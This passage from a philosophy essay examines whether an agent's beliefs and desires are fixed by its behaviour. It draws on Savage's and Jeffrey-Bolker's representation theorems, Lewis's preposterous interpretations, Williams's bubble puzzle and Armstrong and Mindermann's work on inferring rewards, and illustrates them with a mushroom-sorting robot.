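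P′(s) · u′(s, o) = P(s) · u(s, o)

for every state and outcome, and the expected utility of an act is a sum of such products. Whenever P gives every state a probability above 0, we can choose any other P′ that does so too and calculate a matching u′. So even if we knew all of the robot's preferences, we would know nothing about how probable it takes K to be.

This is consistent with Savage's theorem, which says that P is unique among assignments whose utilities don't vary with the state. His axioms allow agents to whom the rival applies. They require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and the rival does so, with safe mushrooms first and burnt ones last in both columns. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that many possible agents satisfy the axioms but have state-dependent utilities. For such agents,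 the theorem produces the wrong probabilities.

We might try to remove the dependence by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "safe mushrooms in winter" and "safe mushrooms in summer" are two outcomes, each with a single utility. But no act can produce safe mushrooms in winter if it is summer, so that outcome has no constant act. Coarser outcomes make constant acts easier to find, but they also make it more likely that an outcome's value depends on the state.

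### The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem

In Jeffrey's theory an agent ranks propositions about acts, states or outcomes by their V, so we don't need to suppose the agent has preferences about impossible acts. Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that if such a ranking satisfies certain axioms, some P and V represent it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson report that Lewis and Davidson both had this theorem in mind when they wrote about interpretation. The axioms are less demanding than Savage's, but they don't fix P and V as uniquely.

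Choose the zero point of utility so that V(W) = 0, where W is the whole space of possibilities. Let k be a number for which 1 + kV(X) stays above 0 for every proposition X with a positive probability. Now define

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + kV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + kV(X))

We can also multiply V′ by any positive constant, since this only changes the unit. Schwarz credits the result to Bolker and Kurt Gödel.

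We can check it for finitely many worlds. P(X) · V(X) is the sum of P(w) · V(w) over the worlds w in X, so these products add over incompatible propositions, as probabilities do. Since P′(X) = P(X) + k · P(X) · V(X), P′ adds in the same way. P′(W) is 1 because V(W) is 0. The definitions imply that P′(X) · V′(X) = P(X) · V(X), so V′(X) is the average of V′(w) over the worlds w in X, weighted by P′. V/(1 + kV) increases whenever V does, so V′ ranks all propositions in the same order as V.

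For example, suppose the robot thinks that this year's mushroom harvest will be good, average or poor, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and utilities of 2, 0 and −1. The average utility is 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, as required. With k = 0.25 we get:

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Good or average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
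| Good or poor | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average or poor | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.8 |
| Poor | 0.5 | −1 | 0.375 | −1.33 |

V and V′ order the propositions in the same way, but P and P′ do not. Under P, a poor harvest is twice as likely as either a good or an average one. Under P′, good and poor harvests are equally likely, and both are more likely than an average one. If we increase k to 0.5, the probability of a good harvest rises to 0.5 and that of a poor one falls to 0.25. So we can't even infer from the robot's preferences which of the two it considers more likely.

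The same thing can happen at the hatch. The eight worlds of the last section have an average utility of 4, and subtracting this gives K a V of 2 and D a V of −3. With k = −0.1, the probability of K falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the probability of D rises from 0.4 to 0.52. On the new assignment, the robot also treats its own act as evidence about the setting, because K has a probability of 0.3 if the robot carries the mushrooms through and 0.6 if it stays put. The transformation is guaranteed to preserve preferences only if they follow evidential expected utility, which takes such evidence into account.

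Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that, for almost any two logically independent propositions, an agent's preferences don't determine which one she thinks is more probable, unless the product of probability and utility is close to 0 for one of them. In their example, Karla has opinions about two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. Surely there can be a fact about which she thinks is more likely, but on their view her preferences don't reveal it.

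This is too strong, because if two propositions have the same V, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and so can't change their order. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions about her career may well have the same V, and then her preferences do settle which one she thinks is more likely. The order can change only if the values are far enough apart for some permitted k to outweigh the difference in probability. Even so, we can't tell from an agent's preferences whether she is confident of what she hopes for, or is less confident but hopes for it more strongly.

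If V had no upper or lower limit, every k other than 0 would make 1 + kV(X) negative for some X, so P would be unique. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find unbounded preferences psychologically questionable. It is also hard to see why limits on someone's desires should make their beliefs indeterminate.

Only one number is missing, so a little more information would be enough. If we knew that the robot thought a good harvest exactly as likely as an average one, we could infer that k is 0. James Joyce adds this kind of information to Jeffrey's theory by including comparisons of how confident an agent is of different propositions, which he doesn't try to derive from preferences. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. For example, an agent might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef.

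Neither addition helps Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's interpreter, who starts from physical facts alone. Joyce's relation is itself a fact about what the agent believes. As for Bradley's proposal, we can let someone choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to think of a choice that would reveal her preference between the two conditionals. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects: it leaves the agent's beliefs open, requires too much of ordinary agents, or relies on information that the physical facts don't supply. This is a serious objection if decision theory alone has to determine the agent's probabilities and utilities. A functionalist can also draw on how the agent's beliefs respond to evidence and on assumptions about what agents typically believe, but then the theorem is no longer what makes the interpretation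 unique.

### From preferences to a state of mind

Even if an agent's preferences singled out one P and one V, these might not be her actual beliefs and desires. In 2000 Lyle Zynda pointed out that we can always describe the same preferences in another way. Define b(X) as 9P(X) + 1, which gives numbers from 1 to 10. At the hatch, b(K) is 6.4 and b(D) is 4.6. These add up to 11, but b(W) is 10, so b violates the laws of probability. Yet an agent who multiplies each utility by b − 1, adds up the results and divides by 9 arrives at the usual scores. For example, carrying the mushrooms through scores (10 · 5.4 + 0 · 3.6)/9 = 6. So why say that P, rather than b, gives her degrees of belief?

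Functionalists can answer that both descriptions attribute the same beliefs to the agent. We have changed both the numbers and the rule for using them, as we do when we switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On both descriptions, the agent is more confident of K than of D, and to the same extent. Zynda's example is still a problem for anyone who wants to prove that real degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation is more troubling for functionalists, because it keeps the rule but changes which propositions the agent considers more probable than others.

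Meacham and Weisberg object more generally that someone's preferences can match those of a possible expected utility maximiser without her having the corresponding beliefs and desires, just as we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller without its being one. In their example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the probabilities and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, but he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise observes that these theorems don't show that the probability function we construct from an agent's preferences must match her degrees of belief.

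A functionalist might deny that the story is possible, since Holmes's new states lack the effects that make a state a desire to endanger Irene. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and say that it adds an assumption to the theorem. They ask whether the assumption is empirical or a matter of definition.

If expected utility theory is an empirical claim about people, there is a lot of evidence against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they would save $10 either way. In experiments, people regularly violate transitivity and the sure-thing principle. The theory might still be approximately true of them, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, fit the data better at the same level of abstraction. If we instead define beliefs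 and desires as the probabilities and utilities that the representation theorem yields, people who violate its axioms have neither beliefs nor desires. Advising anyone to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, since everyone with beliefs and desires would do so automatically.

The empirical objection affects Lewis's account of Karl but not the mushroom robot, whose designer built it to maximise expected utility. Lewis can say that the role comes from our common-sense understanding of persons and that a state need only play it approximately. But if another theory describes the typical connections between belief, desire and choice more accurately, it is unclear why expected utility theory should define the role.

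Switching to prospect theory would give us a better description of people, but it would make their beliefs harder to infer. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in a footnote, we can use the theory to infer "decision weights" from an agent's preferences. It assumes that these weights correspond to degrees of belief, but we can't work out from the preferences which ones. Prospect theory also assumes that people first simplify a decision problem in their heads, and the interpreter would have to find out how.

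There may also be beliefs without preferences. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who looks at the mountains and has many opinions about them, but is indifferent to everything. In our terms, his V is the same at every world, so every act has the same expected utility whatever P is. His preferences are compatible with every probability function, yet he seems to have definite beliefs. This is a strong objection to the view that having beliefs just is having certain preferences, but a weaker one to a functionalist who looks at what a state typically does. If the monk's brain is in a state that makes other people bet that Everest is the higher mountain, we can say that he believes it too, even though he wouldn't bet.

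### From choices to preferences

So far we have taken the agent's preferences for granted. But a preference is a state with content, so a functionalist has to explain what makes it true that the robot prefers the first hatch to the linked one. The usual answer is that the robot would choose the first hatch if these were its only options. Elliott argues that this answer is false in general, and that the theorems therefore tell us little about interpretation.

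Suppose the robot has the jar, both hatches and the furnace in front of it, and it uses the jar. This shows that it ranks the jar first, but not how it ranks the rest. To learn which hatch it prefers, we have to remove the jar and the furnace. But the robot has to notice that they are gone before it will act differently, and noticing this may change its other beliefs. For example, it may suspect that whoever removed them also reset the hatches. Its choice then reveals which hatch it prefers given that suspicion, and it may have preferred the other one before.

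Elliott makes the point more precise. To preserve the robot's ranking of the two hatches, we would have to make it conditionalise on the proposition that it will use one hatch or the other. But when we clear the room, it learns the much stronger proposition that nothing else is possible. The difference may be negligible when we remove one jar, but real agents have a huge number of options. Someone deciding between a Thai and an Italian restaurant could also dance like a chicken or sing a Springsteen ballad. If she became convinced that only two of these things were possible, she would have to change her view of how the world works, and we can't expect her to rank them as she does now. The theorems require preferences across a very wide range of options, so we can't consider only the cases where the difference is negligible.

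An engineer could avoid this problem in the database robot by deleting the jar from the list of commands that the processor compares, while leaving the probabilities alone. The robot would then choose between the remaining options without having learnt anything. But the engineer would have to know which part of the machine holds the probabilities, and we can't infer that from the robot's choices.

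Lewis defines fit in terms of possible courses of evidence, not choices from imaginary menus. We can still use the room without the jar as a test, because a candidate P already implies what the robot would believe on seeing that the jar is gone. If a pair predicts that the robot will then use the first hatch, and the robot doesn't, we can reject the pair. This tests the whole pair at once, including what it implies about what the missing jar indicates, rather than first establishing a complete ranking and then applying Savage's theorem to it.

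Elliott uses this to explain why Lewis could claim in 1983 that behaviour falls far short of determining beliefs and desires, without mentioning theorems that he must have known. Schwarz had suggested that Lewis distrusted the theorems because they require such a rich set of acts. Elliott replies that Lewis's claim would hold however rich the set was, because the theorems start from preferences, which an agent's behaviour in response to evidence doesn't determine.

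On Elliott's view, the theorems are still useful to someone who wants to reduce some mental states to others, such as degrees of belief to preferences. A functionalist can also use them to work out how probabilities, utilities and preferences constrain one another inside an agent. For example, two robots with different probabilities must differ in some preference if Savage's assumptions hold, but they needn't if we allow state-dependent utilities. An engineer who changes the robot's entry for K from 0.6 to 0.2, and adjusts its utilities as in the winter and summer example, will leave all its preferences among the nine acts unchanged.

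## Why absurd assignments fit the same behaviour

A robot that gives K a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.6 still has an ordinary opinion about the hatch, but much stranger opinions would fit its behaviour too. Lewis shows how to turn any sensible assignment that fits an agent into a "preposterous" one that fits equally well. His argument works because, by his definition, fit depends only on what the agent would do after each possible course of evidence.

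### Equivalent worlds

Two worlds are equivalent if the agent receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. At the hatch, the robot never finds out how the mechanism is set. So if it carries the mushrooms through, the world where the mechanism keeps them is equivalent to the world where the mechanism destroys them.

Each world belongs to exactly one class of equivalent worlds. Like any other proposition, a class c has a probability P(c), which is the sum of its worlds' probabilities, and a value V(c), which is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

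Equivalent worlds never differ in what the agent does, so an act A includes either all the worlds in a class or none of them. The same is true of a piece of evidence E. We can therefore calculate the value of an act class by class, without looking at individual worlds:

V(A) = the sum, over all classes c in A, of P(c | A) · V(c)

Now suppose that evidence E arrives. Conditionalising on E doesn't change the proportions within any class that remains, so the average value of that class doesn't change either. After E, the value of A is

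the sum, over all classes c in both A and E, of P(c | A and E) · V(c)

This formula contains only the totals and averages of whole classes. Two assignments that agree on these rank the agent's acts in the same way after any evidence, however they distribute probability and value within each class, so either both fit the agent or neither does.

This matters because equivalent worlds can be very different. Lewis notes that any decent world is equivalent to "horrendously counterinductive worlds", where things the agent never observes break the patterns in what it does observe. It is also equivalent to worlds where everything unobserved is horribly nasty. Suppose a sensible assignment gives a decent world a high probability and one of its counterinductive equivalents a low one. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and values, the total probability and average value of their class stay the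 same. Enough such swaps turn a sensible agent into one that confidently expects the patterns to break, or that longs for the nasty worlds.

### A robot that expects destruction

We can see how this works at the hatch. Suppose that before the robot decides, it gives each act a probability of 0.5, independently of the setting. Instead of exchanging worlds, we can move all the probability in each class to the world where the mechanism destroys mushrooms, and give that world the average value of its class:

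| World | Original P | Original V | Rival P | Rival V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and K: carries them through, mechanism set to keep | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | any |
| L and D: carries them through, mechanism set to destroy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| S and K: stays put, mechanism set to keep | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | any |
| S and D: stays put, mechanism set to destroy | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

On the original assignment, the average value of carrying the mushrooms through is (0.3 · 10 + 0.2 · 0)/0.5 = 6, and the average value of staying put is 2. The rival assignment yields the same two averages, so it also predicts that the robot will carry the mushrooms through. But on the rival assignment, the robot is certain that the mechanism will destroy the mushrooms, and it likes carrying them to their destruction.

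We could also give each of the four worlds a probability of 0.25 and assign a value of 6 to both L worlds and 2 to both S worlds. The robot would then have no idea how the mechanism is set, and it would value carrying the mushrooms through hatches regardless of what happens to them.

Giving the robot evidence doesn't help exclude these rivals. In the version where the robot can see whether the hatch is rusty, the original robot takes rust as a sign that the mechanism will destroy the mushrooms, so carrying them through scores about 9.2 at a clean hatch and 1.25 at a rusty one. The rival robot expects destruction at both hatches, but we can assign it a utility of 9.2 for destruction behind a clean hatch and 1.25 for destruction behind a rusty one. It will then go through the clean hatch and stay put at the rusty one, so its preference about hatches produces the same behaviour as the original's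 belief about rust.

Suppose the mechanism is reset before each delivery, and some hatches have a window that lets the robot see what happens. Worlds where it sees the mushrooms survive are not equivalent to worlds where it sees them destroyed, so we can't move probability between them. But we can move probability among the worlds where it doesn't look. The rival robot then believes that the mechanism often preserves mushrooms when the robot is watching and always destroys them when it isn't. If the original robot sees mushrooms survive a hundred deliveries, it becomes more willing to use a hatch without a window. The rival does too, because it places a higher value on unseen destruction that follows a hundred visible survivals.

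So some assignments don't fit the robot's behaviour. These rival assignments all agree with the original about how likely the robot is to see rust, or to see mushrooms survive behind a window. They differ only on questions that the robot's evidence and behaviour leave open.

### Unobserved emeralds

Schwarz reconstructs the argument with an example about emeralds. He leaves out evidence and puts two worlds in the same class if the agent performs exactly the same acts in both. Suppose that even a complete description of what the agent does doesn't settle whether unobserved emeralds are green or blue. Then every class contains worlds of both kinds. For each class, we pick a world where unobserved emeralds are blue and give it the total probability and the average value of the class. All other worlds get probability 0. The new assignment fits the agent's behaviour as well as the original, but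 it makes her certain that unobserved emeralds are blue. We could use the same method to make her certain that they are red or purple.

Asking a person what she believes doesn't help. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes a woman who has seen many green emeralds in many places and is disposed to say "all emeralds are green". Saying this is behaviour, so she says it in every world of its class, including those where the emeralds she never meets are blue. An interpreter can't use the meaning of "green" to find out what she believes, because for Lewis that meaning depends on what she and other speakers believe and desire. Her word could mean *grue*, a property that differs from green only in things that neither she nor anyone she talks to could have come across.

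In the early blog post *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, Schwarz doubts that the resulting indeterminacy is radical. The deviant assignments differ from sensible ones only about rather remote possibilities, and Lewis's argument concerns a simplified model with a single agent. Elsewhere, Lewis also considers what a state does in other people, actual and merely possible. Schwarz suggests that the difference between taking grass to be green and taking it to be grue would surely show in some of them.

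This works against a deviant belief about a particular place, such as that emeralds in Colombia's unopened mines are blue, because someone in the same brain state might live next to one of those mines when it opens. But Lewis takes the contents of belief to be egocentric, so the deviant belief could be that emeralds I never observe are blue. Nobody in this state will ever observe an exception, wherever they live. Considering more people therefore rules out some deviant assignments, but not the ones Lewis needs.

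### Why the uniqueness theorems don't exclude the rivals

Savage's theorem derives exactly one probability function from an agent's preferences, which seems to conflict with the existence of rivals like these. Schwarz considers several explanations. Pointing out that Savage's axioms are unrealistic isn't enough, because Lewis's argument doesn't rely on agents who violate them. Lewis uses evidential expected utility, as the Jeffrey-Bolker theorem does, but Schwarz thinks the two kinds of indeterminacy are different, and the formulas support him. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation changes the probability of any act or piece of evidence whose value differs from the average. Lewis's rearrangement leaves these probabilities unchanged and, unlike the transformation, also works if V is unbounded.

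According to Schwarz, the crucial difference is in what counts as an act and what counts as an outcome. Savage allows both a bet that leads to the outcome Good only if unobserved emeralds are green and an act that guarantees Good. Suppose we count securing Good as something the agent does, even when she does it by betting. If she takes the bet on green and secures Good, unobserved emeralds must be green. A complete description of her acts would then settle their colour, so worlds with green emeralds would no longer be in the same class as worlds with blue ones. If there are enough acts like this, each class contains only one world, leaving nothing to rearrange.

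The same thing happens at the hatch if we count making the mushrooms safe as one of the robot's acts. If the robot makes the mushrooms safe by carrying them through, the mechanism must be set to keep them. But if its act is only to send a current to its wheels, the mechanism could be on either setting.

The robot's options now also include the linked hatch, the jar and the furnace. The following table compares the original assignment with two alternatives. In the first, the pessimist, the robot is certain that the first hatch destroys mushrooms and the linked hatch keeps them. In the second, the mirror image, the robot wants its mushrooms burnt, and takes the jar for a furnace and the furnace for a jar.

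| Act | Original | Pessimist | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hatch | 0.6 chance of safe mushrooms: 6 | burnt mushrooms, worth 6 here: 6 | 0.6 chance of burnt mushrooms: 6 |
| Linked hatch | 0.4 chance of safe mushrooms: 4 | safe mushrooms, worth 4 here: 4 | 0.4 chance of burnt mushrooms: 4 |
| Jar | safe mushrooms: 10 | safe mushrooms: 10 | burnt mushrooms: 10 |
| Furnace | burnt mushrooms: 0 | burnt mushrooms: 0 | safe mushrooms: 0 |
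| Stay put | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot never checks on the mushrooms afterwards, all three assignments fit the same behaviour. Savage's framework excludes the pessimist because it gives each outcome a single utility, whereas the pessimist values burnt mushrooms at 6 in one place and at 0 in another. It excludes the mirror image because it identifies the jar with the function that leads to safe mushrooms in every state, so an agent who chooses the jar can't be wrong about what the jar does. The theorem delivers a unique P only because of these assumptions about the agent's values and beliefs.

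Schwarz considers requiring the value of an outcome to be generally independent of the choices that led to it. This would rule out the pessimist, since burnt mushrooms would have to be equally bad whatever choice led to them. But the mirror image meets the requirement, because it values burnt mushrooms at 10 and safe ones at 0 however they got that way.

### Do real agents have enough bets?

Perhaps we could offer people bets in place of Savage's acts. Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $100 if the emeralds in a sealed mine are green, then later opens the mine and pays the winners. A buyer's future evidence then depends on the colour of the emeralds, so worlds where they are green are not equivalent to worlds where they are blue. Her choice of ticket helps to show what she expects, but only about emeralds whose colour she will find out.

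To bet on emeralds that never affect her evidence, she would need a ticket that pays out without her noticing, perhaps to a charity after her death. She might well choose the ticket marked "green", but she is only reaching for a piece of card. So an interpreter can say that she is certain the emeralds are blue and believes that this ticket pays out if they are. As with Bob's button, an act that by definition pays out if the emeralds are green isn't an option for anyone who doubts that the ticket works.

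Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, considers a more extravagant bet, in which God offers you a choice between almost any proposition and its negation. You would still have to indicate your choice to God, and that would be your immediate act. Even someone who believed she could make anything true by wiggling her fingers would immediately choose only to wiggle them.

The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem doesn't need Savage's acts, but it needs preferences among arbitrary propositions. At the hatch, the original assignment gives K a value of 6 and D a value of 1. Exchanging K and D throughout the table of four worlds swaps these values. The robot's preference between K and D would distinguish the two assignments, but the robot can't choose the setting. Williams makes the same point about people, who can't choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. Real agents can bet on many things they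 may later find out about, but they seem to have no bets that would distinguish between equivalent worlds, since any such act would have to include more than what the agent immediately does.

### The bubble puzzle

Williams uses Lewis's argument to ask whether we can have thoughts about anything beyond our immediate surroundings. In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the banknotes will fly up and he can catch them. He hits it, and would do the same in similar situations. We would naturally say that Karl wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will help. But we could also say that he believes things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and that he wants to be rich in a world like that. If he gives hardly any probability to normal worlds, it doesn't matter what he would like to happen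 in them. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw.

To generalise this, Williams defines an agent's bubble at a time as a part of the world large enough to determine what evidence the agent receives and what it does at that time. The whole bubble combines these parts over the agent's life. For any world the agent considers possible, there is another that contains an exact duplicate of the whole bubble and nothing else. The two worlds are equivalent, so we can move all the probability from each ordinary world to the one containing only the duplicate, adjust the values, and get an assignment that fits the same behaviour. On this assignment, Karl is certain that nothing exists outside his whole bubble.

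An interpreter could even assign no probabilities or values to anything smaller than a class. Karl would then have no opinion about whether anything exists outside his bubble, and none of his thoughts would distinguish one answer from the other. If all these interpretations are equally correct, there is no fact about whether you are thinking about distant stars or only about a local region that is just as it would be if those stars existed. Williams uses the term "representational scepticism" for the view that we cannot think about the external world.

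The puzzle adds several things to Lewis's case. First, it arises even when the interpreter is given much more information to start with. Lewis wants to derive everything from physical facts, so someone might blame the indeterminacy on how little those facts include. Williams lets the interpreter know that Karl sees a cube three metres to his left, and that he decides to throw it at some trumpets instead of sitting on it and enduring the noise. These descriptions already specify what Karl's perceptions and choices are about. They determine what happens inside the bubble but leave the rest of the world open.

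Williams also explains that the extent of the indeterminacy depends on one's theory of perception and action. If you are sitting in a windowless room, your present bubble might end at the walls. If your immediate evidence includes the stars you see, and your immediate actions include smashing houses with an avalanche you start from a mountaintop, your bubble is enormous. If you are immediately aware only of sense data, and your only immediate actions are attempts to move, your bubble hardly extends beyond your mind. The bubble has limits on all these theories, so a version of the puzzle arises for each.

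Absurd assignments can still fit the same behaviour even if evidence doesn't make anything certain, because a Jeffrey update is a weighted average of ordinary conditionalisations. If two assignments agree on all the classes and the weights are the same for both, they will still agree after the update. However, the classes must be small enough to separate the propositions whose probabilities the experience directly changes. In Williams's example, friends tell you that the world is counterinductive, and your experience directly gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.0001. The hypothesis would then count as evidence, and counterinductive worlds could no longer share a class with normal ones. But using this restriction to rule out absurd assignments would require a theory of which propositions an experience directly affects, and, as the input problem shows, such a theory is hard to find.

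Williams points out that Schwarz's solution to the input problem makes the puzzle worse, because the agent's evidence then consists of bare tags. Since the mushroom robot also chooses between tags, its bubble contains only a sequence of tags for signals and commands. For each sequence, we can move all the probability to a world where there has never been a mushroom and something else affects the camera in the same way. The robot would behave as before, although its probability that there is a mushroom to the left would be 0 instead of 0.8. So the puzzle also arises for objects near the robot, as well as for remote parts of the universe.

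The problem also doesn't depend on which theory of rational action we choose. Lewis's exchanges don't always preserve an agent's choices under causal expected utility, but Williams finds a different rearrangement that preserves them.

Someone sympathetic to George Berkeley, who held that ordinary objects are made up of ideas, could respond by denying that the possibilities needed for the deviant assignments exist. As Williams explains, such an idealist would say that worlds with the same patterns of experience and will are the same world. In our terms, each class would become a single point in W, leaving nothing to rearrange. But at the hatch W would then contain only two points, one for each act. We could no longer describe the robot as having any opinion about K, so we would lose its original belief about the mechanism along with the rival ones.

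David Chalmers thinks that perception gives us enough to think about things outside the bubble. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, which discusses Williams's later book on the subject, he supposes that perception extends to 100 metres and can represent two things as being one metre apart. If the thinker has a concept that inherits its content from such perception, she can use it repeatedly to form the thought that there are objects 200 metres away. With colour concepts, she can add that some of them are green. Since these thoughts are about things outside the bubble, Chalmers concludes that little of the puzzle remains.

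His reply assumes that perceptions and thoughts have parts, and that a part can keep its content when it passes from one to the other. This may well be true of people, and it could also be true of a robot that builds the sentences in its database from symbols that its camera system also uses. But the Bayesian role is defined only by the probabilities and utilities of whole propositions, and a machine can play this role without such symbols. For example, the robot that looks up its movements in an enormous table has no concept of a metre that it could apply both to what it sees and to what it doesn't.

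## Whether simplicity could exclude the absurd assignments

Many deviant assignments look needlessly complicated. A robot has a more complicated view of hatches if it expects the mechanism to work differently when it isn't watching. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Perhaps an interpreter could likewise choose the simplest assignment that fits the agent. We could state this constraint without mentioning emeralds or mushrooms, or saying what agents typically believe or want.

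Lewis's definition of fit causes a problem for appeals to simplicity. If V is 0 at every world, as it might be for the Zen monk, no alternative is better than what the agent does. So this V fits the mushroom robot, Karl and everyone else, and it is hard to think of a simpler one. If we chose the simplest assignment that fits, we would conclude that everyone is as indifferent as the monk. We could avoid this by requiring the assignment to rank the agent's actual behaviour strictly above the alternatives, but other degenerate assignments would pass that test.

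### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a similar problem in machine learning. To build machines that help people, engineers try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They usually assume that people choose optimally, apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so Armstrong and Mindermann allow both a person's goals and the way she pursues them to vary.

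A policy π specifies an action for each situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it includes all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. The pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if

p(R) = π

The observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching her for longer won't help. But every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner will produce that policy from those rewards. Whatever a machine does to serve her without knowing anything about her planner, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

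To choose between compatible pairs, we might look for the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Armstrong and Mindermann define three degenerate pairs:

- The *greedy* pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
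- The *reversed* pair gives −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The *indifferent* pair gives a reward of 0 for everything. Its planner returns π for any reward function.

In the version of the hatch where the robot can see rust, its policy is to carry the mushrooms through a clean hatch and stay put at a rusty one. For comparison, the "sensible" column lists the original assignment's expected utilities, divided by 10 to keep them in the permitted range.

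| | Sensible | Greedy | Reversed | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hatch, carry through | 0.92 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Clean hatch, stay put | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rusty hatch, carry through | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rusty hatch, stay put | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| What the planner picks | highest number | highest number | lowest number | π, whatever the numbers |

All four columns predict the same behaviour. On the greedy reading, the robot doesn't care about mushrooms but likes going through clean hatches and standing in front of rusty ones. On the reversed reading, it hates both and always does what it hates most. On the indifferent reading, it has habits but no desires.

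The degenerate pairs are so simple because each can be built from the simplest compatible pair with a little extra code. Let n be the length of the shortest program that produces a compatible pair. Adding an instruction to apply that pair's planner to its reward function gives π. A few more lines turn π into the greedy pair, whose reward function rewards whatever π prescribes and whose planner picks the action with the highest reward. The resulting program has length at most n + c, where c is the length of the added code, so the greedy pair is within c of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the reversed and indifferent pairs.

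We can also reverse both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair (p, R). If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every account of what someone wants, there is an account of almost exactly the same complexity on which she wants the opposite.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. We could count running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as π itself. We could limit the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward function alone, but each degenerate pair has one part that is as simple as possible. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but we could still treat the robot as greedy in some situations and indifferent in the rest.

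### Is the sensible pair the simplest?

The proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. If the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, the degenerate pairs will be a few lines longer, and a strict application of Occam's razor will exclude them. The same construction works in physics. We could use the best theory of the universe to generate a list of everything that ever happens, and call the list a law of nature. This "law" would be only slightly more complex than the theory, but nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics.

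So Armstrong and Mindermann need another premise, that the sensible pair for a human being is well above the minimum complexity. They offer this as a conjecture. One of their reasons is anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how far each offer departs from what the person really wants, but the policy specifies only what she would pay. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about which choices are rational. This suggests that a sensible pair contains many details that we can't infer from the policy.

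This isn't conclusive, because any pair, even the simplest, contains more information than the policy it generates. A sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate what someone does. This is quite likely for the mushroom robot, because its designer wrote a program that stores probabilities and utilities and maximises expected utility, and a list of the robot's movements in thousands of situations would be much longer. The conjecture is more plausible for people, since nobody designed them to maximise anything. But even for the robot, only a line or two of code separates the sensible pair from its reversal, and it would be odd if that small difference made it true that the robot likes mushrooms to be safe.

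Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In principle, people face the same problem as a machine, yet they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn by observation.

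### Goals and beliefs for any system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems we can interpret as having goals and beliefs. The "intentional stance" is Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system does by treating it as a rational agent. They describe a system by the probabilities of its outputs after any sequence of inputs. To interpret it, we imagine an environment that responds to its outputs, sends it inputs, and sometimes produces an event called "success", which the system can't observe. This environment represents the system's beliefs, and the system's goal is for success to occur at least once. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would make that more likely in the imagined environment.

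Every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. McGregor and colleagues don't define "trivial", but an example from the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), shows how little an interpretation may require. In the "doom" environment, success never occurs, so every way of behaving has the same 0 chance of success and all of them are optimal. We can therefore interpret any system as having a goal that it believes to be hopeless. We learn nothing about the system from this, just as we learn nothing about the robot from a V of 0 at every world.

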